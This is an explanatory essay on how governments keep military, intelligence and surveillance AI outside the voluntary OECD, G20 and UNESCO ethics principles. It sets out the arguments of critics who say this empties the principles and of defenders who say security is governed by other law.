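# National security exemptions and voluntary AI ethics principles

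## What the voluntary AI principles are and how states keep security outside them

Voluntary AI principles are international texts on how to build and use artificial intelligence that governments endorse without being legally bound by them. The main ones come from the OECD, an economic policy organisation of mostly rich democracies (May 2019), the G20 group of large economies (June 2019), and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture (November 2021). Almost every government has endorsed at least one. Many of the same governments keep military, intelligence or surveillance uses of AI under separate rules, or publish no rules for them. A security exemption is any means by which a state keeps such uses outside a text it has endorsed.

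China, for example, joined the other members of UNESCO on 23 November 2021 in adopting the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), under which AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, had already been running the Integrated Joint Operations Platform for several years. This system pools data from cameras, checkpoints and phones and picks out residents for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch had published an analysis of the police app behind it in 2019. IPS News pointed out in its report on the adoption that UNESCO's 193 members include other countries known to use AI and other technologies for this kind of surveillance.

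### The three texts

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which is not legally binding, came first. The OECD's Council adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May 2019, updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and revised the principles in May 2024, mainly to address generative AI. The organisation has 38 members, but other governments can adhere too, and by May 2024 the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the European Union. Five principles apply to everyone who builds or runs AI: inclusive growth and sustainability, respect for the rule of law and human rights, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Five further recommendations are for governments alone and look much like industrial policy. They cover funding research, building digital infrastructure, adapting regulation, retraining workers and cooperating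 abroad.

The G20 adopted the OECD's wording within three weeks. G20 ministers (2019), meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, annexed the principles to a joint statement and labelled them non-binding, and G20 leaders welcomed them on the same terms at Osaka later that month. This brought in China, Russia and India, which are not OECD members. The G20 (2019) "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic usage implies neither approval nor disapproval. Under the Saudi presidency of 2020, digital ministers supported both the principles and the recommendations in a statement carried by Eye of Riyadh, *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*. Each committed to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", which leaves them plenty of room to exempt defence.

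The G20 looks unlikely to build much on this soon. Ahead of the leaders' summit in Miami in December 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Washington would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Ministers meeting in North Carolina in September did agree on a statement covering AI, research, intellectual property, workforce and supply chains, according to *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026).

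UNESCO's text is the longest of the three, at 141 paragraphs, and the most demanding. Experts from 102 member states negotiated it over two weeks in April and June 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). All 193 members adopted it unanimously that November, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (2022). The United States was not among them, having left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023 and gave notice in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. The text contains ten principles and eleven areas of policy. Governments should assess the ethical impact of AI systems, monitor the ones that public authorities run, and investigate and redress the harm they cause. All of this applies "on a voluntary basis". Unlike the other two texts, UNESCO's names particular uses as unacceptable, including social scoring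 and mass surveillance. It also addresses states both as lawmakers and as "AI actors" in their own right, so a ministry that runs its own system can't easily claim that the guidance was meant for companies.

### What an endorsement commits a state to

The substance of a UNESCO recommendation is voluntary, but some of the procedure is mandatory. UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996) contains the organisation's constitution, which is a treaty, and the rules made under it. The General Conference, where every member has one vote, needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a convention but only a simple majority for a recommendation. Each member must then put the recommendation before its competent national authorities within a year of the close of the session, and must report to UNESCO on what it has done. These duties would apply even to a member that voted against the recommendation,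 but no member would have to change its laws. In remarks quoted by Computer Weekly, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, described the result as a global framework that gives member states the responsibility to apply it.

OECD members could have adopted a binding Decision on AI but chose a Recommendation, which the OECD describes as a political commitment carrying an expectation that adherents "will do their best to implement" it. Follow-up consists of reports from the OECD's digital policy committee, which must tell the Council how implementation is going within five years of a revision and at least every ten years after that. The Recommendation gives no body the power to find an adherent in breach.

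G20 endorsement is even weaker. The group has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and in 2019 its members endorsed the principles in a few lines of a communiqué and an annex. They undertook to follow a "human-centered approach" guided by the principles, but nobody has to report on whether they did.

States presumably exempt national security from voluntary principles because endorsing them has political consequences, even though it creates no legal duties. Opposition parties and campaigners can quote the text against a minister, officials borrow its phrases when they draft binding law, and allies may ask awkward questions. An exemption limits these consequences in advance.

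### Why these are not "reservations"

The word "reservation" has a narrower meaning in treaty law than in the common description of a government as having "reservations" about a voluntary text. Article 2(1)(d) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines it as "a unilateral statement, however phrased or named", which a state makes on signing, ratifying or otherwise joining a treaty, and by which it "purports to exclude or to modify the legal effect of certain provisions" as they apply to itself. Armenia made a reservation to the Vienna Convention itself. According to United Nations treaty records, Armenia stated that it does not consider itself bound by Article 66, which sets out how states are to settle certain disputes about treaties.

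The definition does not fit a voluntary text, for two reasons. First, Article 2(1)(a) of the same convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", and the three AI texts are not such agreements. Second, a reservation removes or changes the legal effect of a provision, and the provisions of a voluntary text have no legal effect. A government that objects to a paragraph of UNESCO's Recommendation therefore only makes its view known.

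The closest parallel in treaty law is arguably the interpretative declaration, in which a state "purports to specify or clarify" what a treaty means without opting out of any of it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, defines interpretative declarations and reservations in its *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), and Right to Education, a campaign group, prints the two definitions side by side. Similarly, when a text is adopted, diplomats can deliver an explanation of position, stating how their government reads the text or which parts it does not accept.

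The difference matters because treaty law also limits reservations. A state may not make one that defeats the object and purpose of the treaty, and the other parties have a right to object. These rules do not apply to voluntary texts. A government can qualify its endorsement as heavily as it likes, or leave the extent of its qualifications unclear, and other governments have no formal way to contest it.

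### How states keep security outside

Governments use at least six means. Some of them operate inside the international text and some at home.

| Means | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Express scope clause | The text covers civilian systems only | UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 (March 2024), on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, applies to the non-military domain |
| Mandate limit | The host organisation has no authority over the subject | UNESCO's Recommendation covers ethical issues "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate" |
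| Recorded objection or explanation of position | A government joins the consensus and puts its disagreement on record | The United States has its own dissenting paragraph in the G20's Osaka declaration of 2019; the subject there is climate, but the same device would serve for defence |
| Domestic law or order | National rules on trustworthy AI exempt security agencies | US Executive Order 13960 (December 2020) leaves out AI in defence and national security systems |
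| Separate defence doctrine | The armed forces write principles of their own | The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 |
| Silence | The text contains nothing about defence, and governments proceed as if it did not apply | The OECD's principles mention neither defence nor national security |

These differ most in how visible they are. A scope clause is public, and every government that adopts the text shares responsibility for it. If a text is silent on security, there is no clause to cite, and the wording alone won't settle whether it covers the military. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and it counts as AI actors the organisations that "deploy or operate AI". An air force that runs target-recognition software meets both definitions. The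 OECD has also advertised the "general scope" of the principles, so a critic can maintain that they already cover the armed forces as written. A defence ministry can reply that trade and digital officials wrote them for the economy and that nobody involved thought otherwise.

UNESCO's mandate limit is less clear than it looks in the table. UNESCO's members listed "security and policing" and "dual use" (technology suited to both civilian and military purposes) among the ethical issues that AI raises, one paragraph after they confined the text to UNESCO's mandate. They also agreed that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. That sentence applies to a hospital, but it is hard to read without thinking of weapons. Under its constitution, UNESCO's purpose is also to contribute to peace and security, though by way of education, science and culture. A government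 can make a decent case that battlefield systems fall outside the Recommendation. The case for excluding police surveillance of its own residents looks weak to me, because the Recommendation explicitly names mass surveillance.

The United States combines these means. The OECD text does not mention defence, and the 2020 order excludes national security systems from the domestic rules. The Pentagon's own principles partly fill the gap, because the order directs security agencies to follow the guidelines written for them. The order also leaves agencies some say over what counts as a national security system. This makes the exemption partly self-judging, meaning that the state invoking it decides, without outside review, when it applies. Binding laws such as the European Union's AI Act also contain security exclusions.

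### Frontier models and the provisions that bear on them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can drop out of the category within a year without changing. Legislators who need a fixed threshold have tended to use computing power. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. None of the three voluntary texts uses the term "frontier model", although the OECD revised its principles in 2024 with general-purpose AI in mind.

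These models are dual use in a strong sense, because the same model can summarise both a company's contracts and an intelligence service's intercepts. Security exemptions usually apply to a particular use or user, but a safety defect in a model is present wherever the model is used. Five kinds of provision therefore matter most here, and the three texts cover them unevenly.

All three sets of principles address human oversight, UNESCO's most fully. UNESCO says that it must always be possible to trace responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, and that humans should make the final determination where a decision is hard to reverse or involves life and death. The OECD recommends "capacity for human agency and oversight", and the G20 uses the older phrase "capacity for human determination".

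Testing gets much less attention. UNESCO recommends that developers broadly test systems that may put human rights at risk before releasing them "in the market", and that governments help develop international standards with measurable levels of safety. Even without an exemption, the testing recommendation might not cover a model built solely for a defence ministry, because such a model never reaches a market. The OECD includes testing and evaluation in its description of an AI system's life cycle and recommends continuous risk management, but does not explicitly call for tests before release.

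The principles themselves make room for security in their provisions on transparency. UNESCO says people should know when an AI system has informed a decision about them and be able to get the reasons, but it accepts in the same paragraph that transparency may have to be balanced against privacy, safety and security. The OECD asks for information on a system's capabilities and limitations, but for details of data and logic only "where feasible and useful". A security agency could withhold a great deal under either wording and still say that it respects the principle.

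Accountability in the OECD text means that those who run AI answer for its proper functioning and keep enough records of data and decisions for someone to analyse what went wrong. UNESCO adds audits and protection for whistle-blowers. Both require an outsider to have access, which secrecy rules exist to prevent.

Of the three sets of principles, only the OECD's includes the power to override or shut down a system. In 2024 the OECD added that mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate, so that people can override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour". The G20's 2019 text has no such clause, and neither does UNESCO's, though its passages on oversight express a similar idea. The Pentagon had addressed this earlier, in a separate set of five defence principles adopted in 2020. One of them is that its AI should be "governable",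 which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

### Three views of the arrangement

Critics argue that security exemptions deprive the principles of substance, because armies, intelligence services and police are where a government's use of AI can hurt people most. Others consider it sound for general principles to govern civilian life while specialised doctrine and international humanitarian law, which binds states in armed conflict whatever technology they use, govern military and security uses. A third camp puts security and sovereignty first, arguing that a state's duty to protect its own people comes before adherence to a voluntary text, especially when its rivals may ignore that text.

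The disagreement is partly factual. People differ over whether separate rules for security exist and are as demanding as the principles, whether anyone outside the agencies can check, and whether endorsing the principles has ever changed what a government did, even in civilian matters. It is harder to establish whether governments would have accepted stronger texts without the exemptions, or no texts at all. No evidence would settle the rest of the disagreement, since people who agree on all these facts can still differ over whether a state should judge its own security needs and how much risk from rivals it should accept to keep its word.

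## The case that security exemptions empty the principles

UN human rights experts and digital rights groups have long argued that AI rules miss most of what matters when they exempt security, though nearly all of this criticism concerns binding law. Ní Aoláin (2023), in *Human rights implications of the development, use and transfer of new technologies*, objected to states' "entrenched practice" of exempting military and national security AI from ordinary oversight. She was then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. She criticised the EU's draft AI Act and a draft Council of Europe convention on AI, writing that leaving national defence out of the convention would "effectively make the proposed convention irrelevant" to the region's most pressing human rights concerns. Her successor, Ben Saul, has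 continued this criticism. The concept note for a March 2026 event on his work, the UN Human Rights Council's *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism* (2026), called for "rejecting the troubling exemptions" in recent legal frameworks for security, military and police AI.

Rights groups wrote less about the UNESCO text, and some of them liked it. In *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), the digital rights group AlgorithmWatch welcomed the passages on mass surveillance and wished the EU's draft AI Act had something similar. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute guessed that one stated aim, to stimulate the "peaceful use" of AI, referred to warfare, and said the phrase needed explaining. According to IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI*, when journalists asked about the lack of binding force, UNESCO officials replied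 that the world needed the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction.

Anyone making the case against exemptions from voluntary principles therefore has to borrow from criticism of laws. In its strongest form, the argument runs like this:

1. Governments do the most serious harm with AI in war, intelligence, policing and border control, and security exemptions take these uses out of the principles.
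2. The government that benefits from an exemption decides when it applies, so it can widen the exemption as it likes.
3. Secrecy stops outsiders from checking what happens under the exemption, or even whether other rules apply there.
4. Endorsing the principles improves a government's reputation at almost no cost, because the conduct that would be expensive to change is exempt.
5. A government with a good reputation faces less pressure, so the endorsement can take the place of reform.

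If all of this is right, the principles restrain governments mainly where they had little wish to misbehave.

### Where the worst harms occur

Staff of Privacy International and Statewatch, two groups that monitor state surveillance, made the first claim most directly when they observed in Just Security's *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable* that the more severe the risks to human rights, the fewer constraints seem to apply at home. They cited reports that Israel's military used AI to select tens of thousands of potential targets in Gaza, and that the US operation in Venezuela in January 2026 relied on AI to map bombing sites. They also cited a study of data protection laws in 14 African countries, which found that security exemptions limited the laws' scope in seven. Privacy International has separately warned that counter-terrorism tools produce unreliable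 risk assessments and can wrongly flag people as threats.

These examples show that exempt uses can be terrible, but not that they are worse overall than civilian ones. In Computer Weekly's report on the UNESCO text, Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch worried about algorithms that wrongly strip poor people of benefits. A welfare system with a modest error rate could hurt far more people than a targeting system, though usually less badly. The premise would fail if civilian agencies were responsible for most of the deaths, wrongful detentions and destitution caused by government AI. That seems unlikely for deaths but quite possible for destitution. How to weigh deaths against destitution is a moral question that counting cases would not answer.

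### Who decides, and how far exemptions stretch

Each state effectively judges its own exemption from voluntary principles, because no outside body can overrule it. Whether governments abuse this freedom is an empirical question. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes two cases that have little to do with security in the ordinary sense. Serbia's government cited national security when it refused to show its equality commissioner an algorithm used in social services. Spain's government gave the same reason for refusing to release the source code of BOSCO, a system that decides who gets help with electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish civil society group, had asked for the code in 2018, and Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to provide access in 2025.

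Both governments were resisting disclosure under domestic rules, so neither case involved an exemption from AI principles. The cases are still good evidence that officials invoke "national security" when it is convenient. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which employs the authors, reviewed the case law and concluded in *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation* that the definition is "easily stretched". The Spanish case also shows that a court can reject an overly broad use of the term, though slowly. But nobody can take a government to court for stretching its exemption from UNESCO's Recommendation.

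Exemptions may also grow over time. Ní Aoláin called the promise of exceptional use "a chimera" because tools that governments adopt for emergencies tend to end up in everyday policing. Her clearest example is drones, which states developed for war and used for strikes they justified as counter-terrorism. By the time of her report, more than 1,000 US police departments and at least 40 British forces were flying drones of some kind. Similarly, the UN Security Council responded to the movement of foreign fighters in 2017 by requiring states to build systems for collecting biometric data, and border agencies now use such data to regulate migrants.

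If security tools spread beyond their original use, civilian life gradually fills with systems that never had to meet the principles. Otherwise, the principles are merely incomplete and could still do some good in hospitals and tax offices. Ní Aoláin chose her examples to illustrate a pattern, though, and a fair test would also count the security technologies that never left their original use. Finding many of them would undermine her claim, as would evidence that governments regularly rule their own systems out of the exemption.

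Critics differ on the remedy. Ní Aoláin wanted the Council of Europe convention to cover defence and the EU's AI Act to regulate systems developed for military or dual-use purposes, though she asked the EU to keep any exemptions proportionate and consistent with existing law. In a 2025 position paper that Just Security quotes, Saul praised the EU's approach on condition that it avoids "excessive exceptions". In 2026 he and several other UN rapporteurs warned that broadly defined national security laws may contribute to misuse, according to Digital Watch's *UN experts warn of growing risks from digital surveillance and AI misuse*. Complaints about excess and breadth are compatible with a narrow exemption that someone outside the security services reviews.

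### What outsiders can check

Secrecy is a problem for researchers as well as campaigners. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because governments often don't publish their rules in these areas, and an unpublished rule "cannot be distinguished from non-existence". As a result, neither defenders nor critics of exemptions can show whether adequate substitute rules exist everywhere.

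Outsiders can sometimes check what security agencies do. Secrecy delayed scrutiny of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, but did not prevent it, and it is now public knowledge that the agency broke the law by combing through Britons' communications records as part of a secret arrangement with the US National Security Agency. Computer Weekly recalled the case when UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation, and noted that a February 2021 GCHQ paper on the responsible use of AI did not mention surveillance.

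Inspectors with security clearance could also do the checking for the public. Ní Aoláin recommended giving oversight bodies direct access to intelligence services' operational systems, which implies she thinks secrecy and real inspection can coexist. If such a body examined an agency's AI systems, published adverse findings and got the agency to change them, critics would have to drop this premise for that country. An annual report from a watchdog that had only read the agency's own summaries wouldn't be enough to refute it.

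### Decoupling

Scholars have long argued that a formal commitment can stand in for reform. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that schools, hospitals and other organisations adopt the offices, programmes and procedures that society expects of them, and gain legitimacy and resources whether or not these improve their work. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, so an organisation that enforced them strictly would work worse, while one that openly rejected them would lose standing. Organisations avoid both problems by decoupling, which means keeping the formal rules without making daily work follow them. They make their goals vague, delegate to professionals and avoid inspections that would document the gap between rules and practice. Outsiders such as accrediting bodies often accept this arrangement.

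A government whose digital ministry endorses AI principles while its defence ministry carries on as before fits Meyer and Rowan's description fairly well. Such a government need not be cynical. Meyer and Rowan thought the confidence and good faith surrounding such rules were "in no way fraudulent" and might even get people to do their best work.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, applied the idea to human rights treaties and argued that ratification may make repression worse, which they call "radical decoupling". They argued that governments often ratify as window dressing, and that ratification can then shield them, because other states find it harder to press a government that has just signed. Guatemala, for example, ratified its first global human rights treaty in 1982 and had ratified all six of the main ones by 1992, yet violations reached an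 extreme in 1994 and 1995. Their statistical analysis of 153 states from 1976 to 1999 supported the argument.

Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer (2008), in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, examined why repressive governments sign human rights treaties. They found that these governments ratify them at least as often as other governments do. By 2006, Sudan had ratified four of the seven major treaties and China five. They argue that ratifying is an easy way to gain legitimacy, especially for rulers with little opposition at home, who needn't fear that anyone will hold them to their word.

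Endorsing AI principles is even easier than ratifying a treaty, but it probably also benefits a government less. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, so no member stands out for having adopted it. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui offer a partial answer, that staying out looks deviant once nearly everyone has joined. But the United States decided in 2025 to leave UNESCO again, which suggests that not every government worries about looking deviant.

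A more basic difficulty is that decoupling means promising something and not doing it, whereas a government that openly excludes its army from a text has made no promise about its army. The charge of decoupling fits better where a text covers the conduct and the state goes ahead anyway, as with UNESCO's passage on mass surveillance, or where a text leaves its scope unstated, so the public can assume it covers more than the government accepts.

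But the treaty research may also contain the best argument against exemptions in particular. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that empty promises can still help, because campaigners can quote them back at governments, and that countries with closer ties to international advocacy groups treat their people better. They called this the "paradox of empty promises". Campaigners can only quote a promise against conduct it covers, so an exemption removes the one way an insincere endorsement might eventually do some good, and removes it where it is most needed.

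Evidence could refute the claims about both reputation and lost pressure. If allies, investors and the press treated endorsing governments no better, endorsement would have brought no reputational gain. If campaigners and other governments pressed them just as hard afterwards, or if defence ministries tightened their own rules and cited the principles as the reason, endorsement would not be replacing reform.

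### Ethics washing

"Ethics washing" is a blunter charge than decoupling because it usually implies a motive. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, says it occurs when ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". Most of the literature is about companies. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) levels the charge at technology firms, although its survey of who has adopted ethical principles also includes the US Department of Defense and the OECD. It reports the criticism that such principles are "too abstract and toothless" to change behaviour reliably.

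*Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) extended the worry to governments, whose non-binding texts might be "window dressing" while unethical uses continue. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), a review of AI principles, found that few of the documents expressed caution about dangerous capabilities or weaponisation, and that the principles lacked specific mechanisms to ensure compliance.

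A gap between principle and practice does not prove bad faith, however. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, treats the gap as the mark of ethics washing but notes that it can also originate with staff who face uncertainty, bad incentives or badly defined roles. A defence official who has never heard of the OECD principles may fail to follow them without engaging in ethics washing.

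One practical test of ethics principles is whether anyone has the authority to refuse a project. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that ethics statements that give no one this authority allow militarisation to go ahead while everyone disclaims responsibility, and it proposes legally protected vetoes over the transfer and deployment of AI research. The same test applies to governments. If an official responsible for applying the principles had blocked an intelligence or military system that the agency wanted, the claim that exemptions empty the principles would be much weaker for that agency.

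### The complaint that ethics displaces human rights law

Other critics think the mistake came earlier, when UNESCO chose to treat the subject as a matter of ethics. The rights group Global Partners Digital (GPD) made this complaint in April 2021, between the two rounds of negotiation, in *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021). It argued that existing human rights law already deals with most of the harms at issue, including discrimination and loss of privacy, and has a global standing that no ethical framework is likely to match. In GPD's view, a separate framework implies that the law is inadequate and makes room for weaker standards. GPD accepted that some people turn to ethics in good faith, but said that others see "an opportunity to avoid their obligations".

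GPD also had practical objections. The draft never fully defined "ethics", and it listed around 100 policy recommendations in no order of priority, with advice on impact assessments appearing alongside encouragement for museums to use AI. The draft required a human to make the final decision only in matters of life and death, whereas GPD wanted the same requirement for criminal sentencing and other decisions that seriously affect people's rights.

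GPD's complaint also applies to security exemptions, although GPD did not discuss them. Human rights law does not exempt security as a whole. A state may restrict privacy or peaceful assembly for security reasons only if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. As Ní Aoláin noted, the UN Human Rights Committee allows no derogation from the right to life, even in armed conflict. A government that discusses AI in terms of ethics instead of law can therefore replace a binding test with voluntary guidance.

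UNESCO seems never to have answered GPD directly, and the closest thing to a reply is in its changes to the draft. GPD conceded that the draft clearly ruled out measures that breach international human rights law. The preamble to the draft by UNESCO (2020) anchored AI in "human rights, values and principles, and moral and ethical reflection". The adopted version changed "human rights" to "human rights and fundamental freedoms". This small change still lists rights beside ethics, which was GPD's objection. The passage on human decisions changed more, since the adopted version covers choices that are hard to reverse as well as those involving life and death.

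A voluntary recommendation can't cancel a treaty obligation. It could displace one only in politics, if officials cited an ethical principle where they would once have cited a human rights covenant. Researchers could look for this in parliamentary debates, court filings and impact assessments from before and after 2021. If references to human rights law held steady or rose as references to UNESCO's text increased, GPD's fear would look misplaced. Campaigners still seek legal protections. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the digital rights group Access Now called in its *Oral Statement* (2026) for binding, human rights-centred standards on surveillance technology and a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of international humanitarian law.

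## The case for principles that leave security to other rules

Governments that exempt security from AI principles mostly deny that this leaves their armies and spies without rules. They argue that law and oversight already cover security, so it is sensible for the principles to leave it out. Scholars of international agreements argue separately that a text covering security would have attracted fewer governments or contained less, and that a modest text that nearly everyone accepts may later become law. This second argument, unlike the first, does not depend on the other rules being good enough.

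### Security already has its own rules

In March 2024 the United States led the UN General Assembly to adopt its first standalone resolution on AI. The Biden administration left out military applications so that they could be discussed on a separate track, according to an official cited in Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024). A senior official quoted in FedScoop's *UN passes first standalone AI resolution* said defence talks were under way in "ample places", including the UN system. The UN has kept the two subjects apart since then. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI, both with mandates for non-military uses only (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026).

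International humanitarian law is the most important of the other rules. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions. These duties apply whether a soldier or a program picks the target. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), adopted that December, affirms that international law "applies to matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI.

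That wording settles less than it seems to, because states disagree about what the law requires. In 2025 a UN-backed group of government experts on autonomous weapons discussed whether humanitarian law already demands human control over such weapons. Austria and Pakistan argued that it does, implicitly. The United States argued that human judgment and control are useful guidance but not an existing legal requirement, Bruun and colleagues report. UNESCO's members had agreed in 2021 that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI, so on this point the voluntary text is clearer than the binding law that is said to make it unnecessary.

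Weapons reviews are a better example of a security rule that goes further than the principles. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, covers any new weapon, means or method of warfare that a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. In practice, military lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether troops can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They can approve it with conditions, such as keeping it away from towns. For an AI system, they would need test results showing how often it mistakes civilians for targets, and they would have to review it again if retraining changed its behaviour.

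More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States, India and Israel are not, although the US military reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The parties have a legal duty to check a system before using it, which neither UNESCO nor the OECD imposes on anyone. But the duty has large gaps. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, and only a minority of parties are known to have a standing procedure. The article also covers only weapons, means and methods of warfare. It doesn't cover a database that ranks residents for police attention, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software that only recommends targets to an officer.

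Domestic oversight could fill some of the gaps. A parliamentary committee can refuse to fund a system, and a court can order an agency to stop using one, neither of which UNESCO can do. This argument depends on strong institutions, so it is a poor one in countries where the legislature never sees the intelligence budget.

### Mandate, expertise and secrecy

Governments also argue that UNESCO and the OECD are the wrong places to write rules for defence. During the 2021 negotiations, a few UNESCO members wanted language against unilateral coercive measures, chiefly economic sanctions. Most of the others refused because these were issues of law and security "which fall beyond the mandate of UNESCO", according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021). But when some members proposed further references to "peace, security and stability", the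 majority rejected them, saying the text already covered these matters sufficiently. That is an odd reason to give if security lies outside UNESCO's mandate. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, has a much firmer basis for the same claim because its 1949 statute expressly excludes national defence.

The argument about expertise is stronger. Twenty-four independent experts, chosen partly for geographical balance, wrote UNESCO's first draft, and the OECD is an economic organisation. Neither has much experience of testing targeting systems or judging an intelligence agency's safeguards, so a defence ministry would have had good reason to ignore their advice on either.

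The last claim is that agencies can't meet some transparency duties for classified systems. UNESCO's members agreed that where they foresee serious threats to human rights, transparency may require sharing code or datasets. Singapore objected that this might "compromise cybersecurity" unless it was clear who would receive them. The objection applied to AI systems generally, but the concern is greater for military ones. Telling a suspect which algorithm flagged him would end the surveillance, and publishing an agency's training data would show rivals which communications it can intercept.

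The need for secrecy justifies an exemption from publication, and perhaps from notifying the people affected. It doesn't justify exempting a whole agency, since officials can still test a secret system and keep records of its decisions for cleared inspectors.

### Hard law and soft law

The argument about norm-building starts from a distinction in political science between hard and soft law. Hard law is precise and legally binding, and it gives a court or other third party the authority to interpret and apply it. An agreement becomes softer as any of these three features weakens. Humanitarian law is legally binding, but third-party authority is weaker because no court has automatic jurisdiction over every war. The AI principles are weak in all three features.

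Governments often prefer soft law for legitimate reasons. It is easier to agree on, requires them to give up less sovereignty and leaves room for compromise between states that want different things. It also suits subjects that nobody understands well yet, as AI clearly was in 2019 and 2021, because governments can learn from a text before they bind themselves to it.

Making a text non-binding can even strengthen its wording, because governments may accept language they would fight over in a treaty. In the UNESCO talks, Russia and Iran wanted a paragraph on open data to mention domestic legislation. A large majority refused, since the text was non-binding anyway and they had agreed not to weaken it. Russia later secured the phrase "on a voluntary basis" in the preamble. When delegates turned to the role of businesses, they cited the phrase as a reason not to weaken the text too much.

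Defenders of the exemption face an awkward objection. If a voluntary text is so easy for governments to accept, they could have accepted a voluntary paragraph on military AI too, unless they feared its political consequences.

### Depth and participation

The value of a weak text depends partly on what its signatories would have done anyway. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define a treaty's depth as how much it changes states' behaviour compared with having no treaty. Other scholars had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties, even without punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that this proves little, because the treaties may require little change, just as a school orchestra may make few mistakes because it plays only easy pieces.

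By this measure, the OECD principles were shallow for at least one important adherent. When the United States joined, Alexander (2019) told Americans in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* that the agreement "aligns with the President's Executive Order on AI", which had been issued three months earlier.

Deeper agreements need more enforcement, because they give each state more to gain by cheating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of a two-period punishment can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Military AI poses a similar problem, since a state that holds back while its rivals don't may lose an advantage. A government that tests its welfare software more carefully doesn't face that risk. Defenders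 of the exemption therefore have a principled reason to treat security differently, because a text with no enforcement was unlikely to restrain armies much.

They also need the claim that covering security would have reduced the number of signatures. Suppose that a deep text that covers security would attract 40 states and change the conduct of each by 10 points on some scale, while a shallow text that leaves security out would attract 190. The table gives the total change for three guesses about how much the shallow text changes each state's conduct, and adds an arrangement in which all 190 states accept the shallow text and 40 of them also accept the deep one.

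| Arrangement | Shallow text changes each state by 3 | By 2 | By 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep text, 40 states | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Shallow text, 190 states | 570 | 380 | 0 |
| Shallow text for all, deep text for 40 | 850 | 700 | 400 |

The shallow text scores higher than the deep one at 3 points per state and slightly lower at 2. If governments endorse only what they were already doing, 190 signatures change nothing. But breadth and depth conflict only if every signatory must accept the same text. Without that requirement, the two-level arrangement never does worse than either alternative.

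Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the same assumption, that one limit applies to every member, produces the trade-off in formal models. Suppose eleven countries differ in how much they want to cut pollution, and a majority vote sets one limit for everyone. If all eleven join, the sixth keenest gets its preferred limit. If only the five keenest join, the third keenest gets its preferred limit, which is stricter. When an agreement can set a different limit for each member, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did, admitting a reluctant country no longer weakens what the others do. Downs and colleagues had themselves answered "We do not know" in 1996 when they asked whether the trade-off was real.

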